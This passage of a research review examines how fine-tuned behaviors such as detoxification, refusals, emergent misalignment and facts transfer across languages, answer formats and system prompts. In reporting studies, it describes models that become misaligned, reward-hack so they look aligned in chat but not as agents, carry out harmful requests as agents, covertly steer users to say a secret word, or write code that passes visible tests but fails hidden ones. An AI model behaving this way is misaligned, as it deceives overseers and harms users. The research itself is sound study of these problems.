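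A model that wrote nonsense would also score as non-toxic, so the researchers checked whether the models' abilities had been damaged. The text became somewhat less fluent and less varied. But one of the larger models, BLOOM-7.1B, scored about the same as before on general tests in four languages, so a collapse in ability doesn't explain the result.

They also looked for the cause inside mGPT. Using a probe trained on English comments, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. Some promoted related words in several languages at once, such as English, Spanish and Russian words for sex. Turning down all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had reduced the activity of the same neurons in every language. The English data had apparently weakened a response that the languages shared, which is good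 evidence that the behavior was tied to an abstract concept.

Refusing dangerous requests also seems to have a component shared across languages, though refusals transfer less reliably. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that safe behavior in several languages depends partly on the same neurons.

Harmful behavior can also transfer across languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, on harmful English data and tested for emergent misalignment in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. It appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The models seemed to contain a misalignment direction common to the languages, and transfer was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with that direction.

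This suggests that the models learned more than a way of answering in English. However, Tiny Aya's developers aimed for balanced performance across languages, so transfer may be easier in it than in other models. The differences between languages are also hard to interpret, because a model that writes poor Yoruba might express harmful views less clearly in it even if the misalignment transferred fully.

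### Side effects of harmless training

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can still change a model's safety, and the effect depends on the language of the data. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 ordinary English instructions and replies, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small open models on each language, with three training runs per combination. They evaluated 357 models in total, including the original models and versions trained with different settings.

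The test was a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, and the measure was how often a model complied. Native speakers checked the translated requests. The researchers tested each model in English and in the language of its training data. These are their results for the smallest model of each family, before and after training:

| Model | Training language | Compliance in English | Compliance in the training language |
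|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | (same test) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | (same test) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | (same test) |
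| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

In all three models, training on Hindi changed the answers to English requests more than training on English did. So the side effect spreads beyond the language of the training data, but unevenly. After Hindi training, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often with English requests and less often with Hindi ones.

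The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mostly changed less. Training Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. But the copy trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. A developer who trained and tested this model only in English would have missed that increase.

Hawkins and colleagues examined several simpler explanations:

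- **General ability.** Changes in compliance had no consistent relation to changes on a short test of general knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B is a doubtful case, since it also became less willing to answer harmless requests. Its apparent gain in safety may just be damage.
- **Translation quality.** Reviewers found that 17% of a sample of the Irish training data was inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. This may explain the odd results for Irish, but quality showed no clear relation to safety among the other languages.
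- **The amount of text available in a language.** In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more text online. The rank correlations were 0.70 and 0.84. In the other four models, and in all the English tests, the relation was not statistically significant.
- **Training settings.** A gentler version of the training produced smaller changes in Gemma-3-1B, but they were still substantial.

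The models' ability in each language remains a possible confound. Before fine-tuning, they usually complied less in other languages than in English, perhaps because they couldn't write a useful answer. Training on Portuguese may have improved their Portuguese enough for them to comply.

### Facts taught in one language

Facts are easier to score than conduct because each question has one right answer. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 questions and short answers about an imaginary future. One question is how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". They translated the set into 16 other languages and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on one language. They then tested each copy on reworded questions in every language. The copy trained on English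 answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu.

GPT-4o-mini could learn and express such facts in low-resource languages, but it often failed to carry them over from English, which helps to explain the low figure for Zulu. Before fine-tuning, it answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly on average, so the facts were new to it. It correctly answered 84% of a set of common-sense questions in Zulu, so it could understand simple text in the language. When the researchers taught it the facts directly in low-resource languages, its accuracy in those languages leveled off at around 80%.

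The model's errors probably don't all come from difficulty finding the right Zulu word. In the published dataset, 24 of the 100 answers are years, which have the same digits in both languages. The model answered only 19% of the questions correctly, so it must have missed some of the years too.

Transfer was easier among related languages such as Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and easier into high-resource languages than into low-resource ones. Accuracy was generally higher when the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. So a model can often use a fact in one language to answer a question in another when the prompt contains it. The difficulty seems to be more in how fine-tuning stores the fact or how the model retrieves it.

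Fictional facts from a small dataset may be a special case. With real facts, a correct answer in Persian may not show transfer, because the model may have read the fact in Persian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deleting facts from the Persian training text. They further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, far more than fine-tuning normally uses.

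The test covered 500 facts, such as Einstein's place of death, with five possible answers for each. The wrong answers were deliberately similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Random guessing would score 20%, and the original English model scored 26.0% in Persian.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None (the English model) | 26.0% |
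| Full text | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, but none about the facts | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer removed | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% |

Removing random sentences made no real difference, so having less text doesn't explain the drop in the other conditions. Deleting only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer was not enough, probably because neighboring sentences still connect the two. Deleting every mention of the subject left accuracy only about six points above the English model's.

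Some of this remainder does look like transfer. After this deletion, the model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it had answered them correctly in English, and 24.4% when it hadn't. If this gap arose only because some questions are easier, the English model should show a similar one, but its figures were 27.5% and 24.1%.

One objection is that the model might have the fact but fail to recognize the subject's name, because the deletion also removed the names in Persian script. The neutral sentences were meant to test this by restoring the names without the facts, and accuracy fell instead of rising. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the neutral sentences were repetitive, and Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetition may have harmed the model or taught it a shallow, Persian-only version of each name.

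When the wrong answers were chosen at random, the model's accuracy in Persian on facts it knew in English rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. A model can often eliminate random answers by matching a Persian name with a Persian city, so an easy test can make transfer look greater than it is.

### Why a fact can stay in one language

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on very small models, of about 2 million parameters each, trained from scratch. The training data gave the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. The researchers wrote these facts in several sentence patterns, which they divided into two sets to serve as two languages. The patterns in one set shared no words with those in the other, but names, cities and years looked the same in both.

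Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. After training, the models answered more than 99% of questions correctly in the language they had learned the fact in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Two properties of the data explain much of this range.

The *informativeness* of a language is how much it helps in guessing the answer. Suppose that half the people in a dataset were born in Athens and half in Paris. Early in training, a model hasn't learned where any particular person was born. The best it can do is give each city a probability of 50%, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Now suppose that 90% of the facts about Athens are in Greek and 90% of those about Paris are in French. A model that notices the language can give the likelier city a probability of 90%, and its average loss falls to:

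−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

In this example, knowing the language reduces the loss by 0.37, which is called the mutual information between the language and the city. If each city appeared equally often in both languages, knowing the language would not reduce the loss.

The *extractability* of a language is how easily a model can tell which language it is reading. One letter is enough to identify Greek, but Spanish and Italian share an alphabet and many words, so telling them apart may take more text.

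If a language is both informative and easy to identify, the model learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the individual facts. Its activations then group sentences by language more than by meaning. When it later learns the facts, it forms a separate representation for each language, and a fact learned in one is not available in the other. If the language is uninformative or hard to identify, sentences with the same meaning have similar activations from early on, and the model forms a single representation that works in both languages.

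Blum and colleagues tested the role of informativeness by adding new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, while the other exaggerated the existing imbalance. Both versions added the same number of examples, and neither added translations of existing facts. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version.

To test extractability, they had the models read single letters instead of whole words, so that identifying the language took longer. Transfer improved, but reading letters might help for some other reason, so they also compared two letter-based versions of the same data. One had all the sentence patterns in lowercase, while the other had one language in capitals, which made it easy to recognize. Models trained on the lowercase version transferred more facts at the same level of shared data. Training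 for ten times as long did not help.

The researchers also devised a *language unification score*:

unification = average of [similarity across languages ÷ similarity within a language]

The score is the average cosine similarity between activations for the same fact in the two languages, divided by the similarity within one language. For example, if these are 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. Across many training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Choosing the best run by its score worked about as well as using a small test set in the other language.

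This correlation probably overstates how well the score would work elsewhere, because the runs differed in how many facts appeared in both languages. That number strongly affects both the score and the accuracy. Computing the score also requires some facts that the model has seen in both languages.

Evidence from full-sized models gives this explanation some support. In four open models, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 (range 0.43 to 0.85) between how much vocabulary a language shared with English and how consistently the models answered factual questions across the two languages. Shared vocabulary makes languages harder to tell apart, as the explanation requires, but languages that share vocabulary with English also tend to resemble it in other ways, which could account for the correlation.

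### How far this explains conduct and facts

The explanation concerns models that learn two languages together from scratch. Fine-tuning on English alone is different, because the language never varies and so carries no information about the right answer. Whether the fine-tuned behavior transfers to other languages must then depend largely on the representations the model already has. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that multilingual models use very similar features for different languages, but also encode, from the early layers onward, which language they are reading.

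This could explain why detoxification crossed languages so well. Insults and obscenity occur in every language, so the language of a text is a poor guide to whether it is toxic, and a model would gain little from learning a separate concept of toxicity for each language. Training in English can then reduce the activation of a representation that all the languages already share, as it did with the 36 neurons in mGPT. A model has no existing representation of a fictional fact. Fine-tuning has to connect a question to a new answer, and nothing in the English data favors building that connection from features that other languages share.

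Refusals don't fit a simple division between conduct and facts, since they are conduct but often fail to transfer. Informativeness may help explain this too. If most of a model's safety training is in English, then English is a good clue that a refusal is expected, and the model may partly tie refusing to the language. This is speculative. None of these studies taught the same model both a fact and a form of conduct and compared the two in the same languages.

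The contrast is also less clear than the headline figures suggest, because the experiments differ in several other ways.

Avoiding toxicity is easier than getting a fact right, because many continuations are harmless but only a specific answer is correct. Weak transfer to another language could therefore be enough to lower toxicity but not to produce an answer such as "genetic analytics".

Comparing the Zulu result with the detoxification average exaggerates the difference between them. The toxicity classifier supported only high- and medium-resource languages, while Zulu made up 0.0025% of the web text that Wang and colleagues used to rank languages. Detoxification was also weakest in languages with little training text, including Hindi and Korean.

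**Frequency.** In the Persian experiment, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text hardly transferred. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model got 46–51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian. This effect of frequency makes it hard to test the role of informativeness with real facts. Facts about Persian subjects transferred less than facts about world-famous ones (25.0% against 41.5%). That would be expected if Persian subjects appear mainly in Persian text, but they were also mentioned far less often in the English text, typically 284 times compared with about 196,000 for the famous ones. The model answered 21.1% of the questions about Persian subjects correctly in English, which is close to guessing, so it had little knowledge to transfer.

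*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that much apparent transfer may come from learning the test format. A model that learns in English to answer in one or two words may score better in every language even if no knowledge has transferred.

### Alignment between languages

If behaviors cross languages through shared representations, the similarity of a model's representations across languages should predict transfer. Researchers often measure this similarity with *bilingual sentence retrieval*. They record a model's activations for a non-English sentence, then look for the English sentence with the most similar activations. Retrieval succeeds if that sentence is the correct translation.

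Li, Yong and Bach used 200 sets of translated toxic prompts to measure retrieval accuracy in mGPT. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with how much English training reduced toxicity in each language, so it accounts for about half the variation in the reduction. Romance and Germanic languages scored high on both measures. However, languages with the least training text tended to score low on both, and a count of training tokens might have predicted the reduction nearly as well.

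*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that similar internal geometry did not reliably mean similar refusal behavior.

A stronger test is to make the languages more similar and see whether transfer improves. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried this with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In both models, retrieval was most accurate in the middle layers. They therefore alternated ordinary fine-tuning with steps that brought translations closer together in a middle layer. The loss for a sentence *s* and its translation *t* was:

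loss = −log [exp(sim(s, t)) / Σ exp(sim(s, v))]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two sentences' average activations, and the sum runs over the candidate sentences *v* in the batch. The loss is low when a sentence is much more similar to its own translation than to the other candidates.

For one task, they fine-tuned the models in five languages to label details in users' requests, such as a date or a place, and tested them in 15 others. The added alignment steps raised the average score out of 100 from 60.2 to 61.7 in Llama 3 and from 53.5 to 55.3 in Qwen 2.5. Languages included in the alignment steps gained about 4 to 5 points, while the rest gained an average of 0.4. Gains were also small for languages with non-Latin scripts. In translation, Llama 3 improved more clearly than Qwen 2.5.

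These gains may not come from better alignment itself. In Llama 3, retrieval accuracy after training on the labeling task was 73.2% with the added steps and 39.4% without them. In Qwen 2.5, it was 20.5% with them and 20.9% without, yet the labeling score improved. On the translation task, the added steps greatly increased Qwen 2.5's retrieval accuracy but improved its translations little. Retrieval accuracy and transfer can therefore change independently.

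Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions that require a model to combine several facts. They traced failures in lower-resource languages to a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that did not pass information to the neurons holding the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning only these heads improved the answers, and the improvement carried over between languages. This fits the evidence from GPT-4o-mini that a fact can be stored in a model but hard to retrieve in another language.

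*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for XLM-R, an older multilingual model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. The researchers aligned copies of the model on four language pairs, such as German and English or Japanese and Kazakh, using seven combinations of training losses. They then fine-tuned each copy on English data, either to identify parts of speech or to classify sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

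When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in either direction, and many of the changes were within the variation between runs. Measures of similarity between the languages did not reliably predict whether a copy would improve or get worse. The weight changes needed for alignment were often nearly perpendicular to those needed for the English tasks, so aligning the languages did little to help the model with the task.

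Alignment helped more when the researchers froze XLM-R and trained only a final classification layer. The combinations that aligned whole sentences then raised topic accuracy from 72% to between 82% and 87%. But fine-tuning the whole model without alignment reached 88%. For parts of speech, the largest gains with a frozen model came from further training on ordinary text, without an alignment loss.

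## Transfer across formats

The same question, in the same language, can appear as ordinary prose, a multiple-choice item or a gap in code, and a model can respond in words or by using a software tool. A behavior tied to an abstract concept should persist across these formats. In experiments, some behaviors persist, while others depend on features as slight as the length of an answer.

Models respond differently to different formats even without fine-tuning. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response version with the same patient, image and question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed one version and failed the other. It passed only the free-response version in ten of these and only the multiple-choice version in six, so neither format was clearly easier. A gap between formats found after fine-tuning may therefore have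 existed before it.

### Harmful advice rewritten as code

Bad medical advice tends to cause more emergent misalignment than insecure code does, but the two datasets differ in format as well as subject. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of format by rewriting the training data. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into coding tasks, and insecure code into advice. They fine-tuned models on each version and asked them the eight standard questions.

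In one of the aesthetic examples, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same answer.

Rewriting the datasets in another format reduced misalignment for every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that advice-style data cause more misalignment because they are closer in format to the test questions. This fits the medical and aesthetic datasets, which caused less misalignment when rewritten as code. But insecure code also caused less misalignment when rewritten as advice, even though this brought it closer to the test questions. That result also contradicts the simpler idea that code is a weaker format.

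Rewriting the coding tasks as advice may have changed the assistant's apparent intent as well as the format. In one of the original tasks, the assistant checks web addresses with a pattern that also accepts look-alike addresses, and it doesn't mention the flaw. In the advice version, it recommends the same pattern but points out the flaw and dismisses fixing it as fussy, which seems less like sabotage and more like a bad opinion. This difference could matter a good deal, because the earlier experiments with insecure code suggest that apparent intent affects how far misalignment spreads.

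A further control would be to paraphrase each dataset without changing its format, which would show how much rewriting alone weakens the effect. Another would be to test every model with both prose and code prompts. Code-like prompts can bring out misalignment that ordinary questions miss, so this would show whether the misalignment had disappeared or had only become harder to see.

The models' activations provide separate evidence that format matters. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from copies of Qwen2.5-32B trained on different datasets. The directions from medical advice and aesthetic preferences, both in conversational form, had an average cosine similarity of +0.80. Those from medical advice and the same advice written as code had only +0.46. Changing the format therefore altered the direction more than changing the subject did, at least for these datasets. (The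 same paper also relates misalignment to a test prompt's distance from the training data.)

### The length of the answers

In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, a misaligned model's apparently lasting recovery depended on the safe answers being longer than the risky ones. Length is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to whether advice is safe. Both sets of answers responded to the same 6,000 financial questions, and GPT-4o had written the safe answers. The quick recovery appeared with both a minimal rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA applied much more widely, so it was not specific to one training method.

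The researchers saw similar trends with medical advice. This is good evidence that answer length affected the result, but it doesn't explain how. Long answers contain more tokens, so the 40 long safe answers that seemed to correct the model may have provided more training than 40 short risky ones. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate long answers with safe advice. Training on equal numbers of tokens from each dataset, then testing the models at fixed answer lengths, could distinguish these explanations. The experiments used only one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the size of the effect in other models is also uncertain.

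### Accidental cues in post-training data

The same problem occurs in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, where the datasets are much larger. Developers assemble these datasets from many parts, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) examines what happens when one part also has a distinctive style. The model may learn to use the style as a signal for the behavior.

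They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its roughly 940,000 supervised training examples. The researchers described the features of each prompt and reply, then looked for prompt features that often occurred alongside an unwanted behavior. They found several such links:

| Feature of the prompt | Where it occurs in the training data | Effect on Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Sometimes writes code nobody asked for |
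| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas | 23% of prompts in one math dataset, 0.07% in the other math datasets | Uses a Python math library 50% more often, although it can't run code |
| Labels such as "Context:" | Data-extraction tasks that ask for very short answers | Answers reasoning questions with 70% fewer tokens |
| "When did X invent Y?" | About 250 examples in which X did not invent Y | Sometimes denies that real inventors invented things |

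The changes to LaTeX and labels also made the model less accurate. With LaTeX, it invented the results of calculations it could not run, and many were wrong. With the labels, its accuracy on 1,500 reasoning questions fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, barely changed on the same relabeled questions, so the labels had not simply made the questions harder.

The evidence is strongest for the inventor questions, because the researchers also changed the training data. Tülu 3 had learned to correctly deny that James Watt invented the airplane, but it then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Training with fewer questions containing false claims reduced this error, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing a larger dataset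 that taught the model to challenge users also reduced the error, so the error came partly from data in other formats.

The developers wanted the model to reject false claims, but it rejected true ones that had the same form. Commercial models make similar mistakes, although the cause is harder to establish without their training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

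### From multiple choice to words

Other behaviors transfer well across formats. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a bet that pays $100 half the time over a guaranteed $50. The data never used words such as "risk" or "chance", and never described the model's preferences.

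When the researchers later asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A copy trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious". The original GPT-4o mostly gave milder answers such as "balanced". The trained models' answers on numerical scales matched their one-word descriptions, and the results were consistent across five training runs.

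In a less direct test, the prompt stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked about photosynthesis. The risk-seeking model tended to answer in German. Its fine-tuning data contained no such rule, so the model must have used something more general than a habit of choosing A or B.

However, the training might have made the model more inclined to give risky-sounding answers about anyone, in which case its self-description would not reflect any knowledge of itself. In support of this, the model also tended to describe a friend named Lucy as risk-seeking, though less strongly. The researchers then added examples in which other people made the choices that the original GPT-4o would have predicted. The model still described itself as risk-seeking, but the effect almost disappeared for other people, including those not mentioned in the new examples.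 A general tendency toward risky words would not easily produce this result.

The transfer also works from long conversations to short questions. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned to steer users into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it itself. The resulting models could report this goal when asked, including in multiple-choice questions.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested a smaller change of format. Open models were trained to choose between two lotteries according to a chosen formula for how much risk to accept. When given four lotteries, the models trained with DPO picked the intended one 71–94% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The behavior transferred less readily to new subjects than to this new format. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the models' answers changed mostly on financial questions and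 much less on health, ethics or recreation.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Multiple-choice training is much less effective at improving answers to open-ended questions. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 exam questions in four formats, with three wordings per format. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on some questions and tested it on others. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

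| Training data | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

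The runs in the second and third rows used the same number of training examples, so the improvement in the third did not come from more training. The 30% was chosen at random. Multiple-choice training raised accuracy by 5.5 points in its own format but did not raise it on open-ended questions. Because the test questions were new, the model probably learned mostly how to handle a list of options, which does not help with open-ended questions.

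Reasoning can transfer better. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes models trained on worked solutions to multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank versions of hard problems. Their accuracy on the original open-ended problems was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with blanks to fill in. Formats that required the model to produce more of the answer itself transferred better. But the test reused the training problems, so some of the success could come from remembering the answers.

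Format also affects how a model reasons. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) compared models trained on multiple-choice questions with models trained on free-form ones. The multiple-choice models reasoned in a more structured and concise way, and the free-form models repeated themselves more. The format of the training data affected reasoning style more than its subject did.

### From a menu to an action

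Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether a preference learned from a menu of options would also guide freer decisions. They wanted models to avoid large gambles but still take good bets. Their target was a standard formula from economics, which assigns a payoff of *x* dollars the utility:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

A coin flip between $100 and nothing then has an average utility of about −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38. An agent following the formula would take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a guaranteed $5.

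The researchers trained some models directly on menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. They trained others on free-form situations, with a copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher's system prompt described a risk-averse character, and the training pushed the student, which didn't have that prompt, to respond as the teacher would. The students never saw a menu with numerical probabilities during training.

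Four of the tests changed the format of the decision. They placed it inside a larger document, required a tool call, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget without a menu. On average across these tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the intended action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the menu-trained versions. But in two Gemma models, menu training worked as well or better.

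The Qwen figures probably overstate the advantage of character training. They come from the best of twelve versions of the character description. Both Qwen models were also more risk-averse than the Gemma models before training, so some of the risk aversion measured afterward may not be a result of the training.

The models' mistakes reveal more about what they learned than the averages do. Without a menu, the menu-trained models often still answered in the layout they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had learned a procedure for one kind of question and applied it to another. In a separate test with bets close to the point of indifference, the larger Gemma model with character training was too cautious every time, because it had learned to avoid risk in general but not how much risk to avoid.

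### From chat to agents

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that good behavior in chat may not carry over to AI agents. An agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, software that supplies the model with information and carries out its commands. In a chat test, the model usually reads a few sentences describing a situation and replies once. An agent may have to notice the same situation among emails and files, choose its own actions and respond to their results over many steps. The scaffold can also give the model a memory and prompt it to plan.

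A relevant result comes from research on reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, to a misaligned model. The model then appeared aligned in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, so anyone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

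Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when working as agents, even without a prompt designed to defeat their safety training. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. The prompt, the possible actions and the task length all differ between the two settings, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference weakens the safe behavior.

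Training models as agents might help but doesn't remove the problem. According to *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), agents often learn to do tasks they weren't trained on without learning to do them safely. The scaffold may also change after training, because outside developers can build their own around the same model.

### Which formats a behavior crosses

Whether a behavior transfers across formats seems to depend largely on whether the format helped predict the behavior during training, as with languages. In Tülu 3's data, LaTeX appeared in 23% of the prompts in one math dataset and 0.07% of those in the others, so seeing LaTeX in a math prompt multiplies the odds that it came from that dataset by about 330. Since 65% of the replies in that dataset used the Python library, a model could lower its training loss by treating LaTeX as a cue to use the library.

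A dataset with only one format is harder to interpret. Because every example shares that format, it can set the whole dataset apart from the model's earlier training, and the model may learn the behavior for that format alone. Yet GPT-4o described itself as bold after fine-tuning on single-format data, so a uniform format does not always keep a behavior local.

Transfer also depends on what the new format requires. A model trained to choose risky options from a menu needs only a general preference for risk to call itself bold, since it already knows the word. Dividing a budget well also requires turning that preference into amounts of money, which the menu training didn't teach. This may be why general attitudes transfer across formats more easily than procedures and precise degrees of a behavior. Refusal is hard to explain this way because it looks like a general attitude but often weakens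 when the model acts as an agent.

Fitting one format too closely may also reduce transfer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fitted a probe on Yes/No questions to read a model's judgment of an answer from its activations, then tested it on questions answered with A or B. Scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A heavily restricted probe scored 0.84 on Yes/No questions and 0.81–0.82 on the A/B versions. With a weaker restriction, the Yes/No score stayed at 0.84, but the A/B scores fell to 0.75–0.79. With the weakest restriction, the A/B scores were 0.62–0.69.

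The more freely fitted probes had presumably picked up details specific to Yes/No questions. A model could do the same if fine-tuning continues after it has learned the general behavior, although fine-tuning changes the model's weights and fitting a probe does not. If so, performance would begin to fall in a new format while still looking steady in the training format, and detecting this would require testing in both.

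## System prompts and the model's default persona

Developers often train a model under one fixed system prompt and want the resulting behavior to appear only there, but it sometimes appears elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures heavily in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT.

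Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor with a passion for knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality had favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher than other responses to the same problem.

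The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Equal proportional rises can still leave a large gap between the two rates. Suppose a habit grows from 1% to 10% of responses under a prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates are ten times higher, but they now differ by almost 10 percentage points, so the habit looks broad when measured by proportional growth and local when measured by the difference in rates.

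The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse models' responses as training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the model's fine-tuning data. The parallel rise during reinforcement learning is evidence that the habit transferred directly between prompts, while GPT-5.5's habit may come largely from the reused responses. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding product, Codex.

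### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain this kind of leak. In their account, a model's default persona influences its behavior under every system prompt, and each prompt also brings out a local persona. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona too, and the behavior spreads to other prompts. If it brings out a very different persona, fine-tuning mostly changes that local persona, and the behavior stays with the training prompt.

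It gives a prediction that researchers can check with measurements made before fine-tuning. For each system prompt *s*, the procedure is:

1. Put the prompt before 10,000 passages of web text and record the model's activations at the last token of each input.
2. Average these activations at each layer. The result, μ(s), is the prompt's persona vector.
3. Compute the cosine distance between this vector and the one for the default prompt, which has no added system message, and average the distance over a band of middle layers:

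d(s) = average over layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

4. Fine-tune a copy of the model under the prompt and measure the narrowness of the new behavior.

Zhao and colleagues used 15 system prompts for each of four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about math, agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, several odd characters such as an amnesiac, and a string of random text. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, producing 120 models in total.

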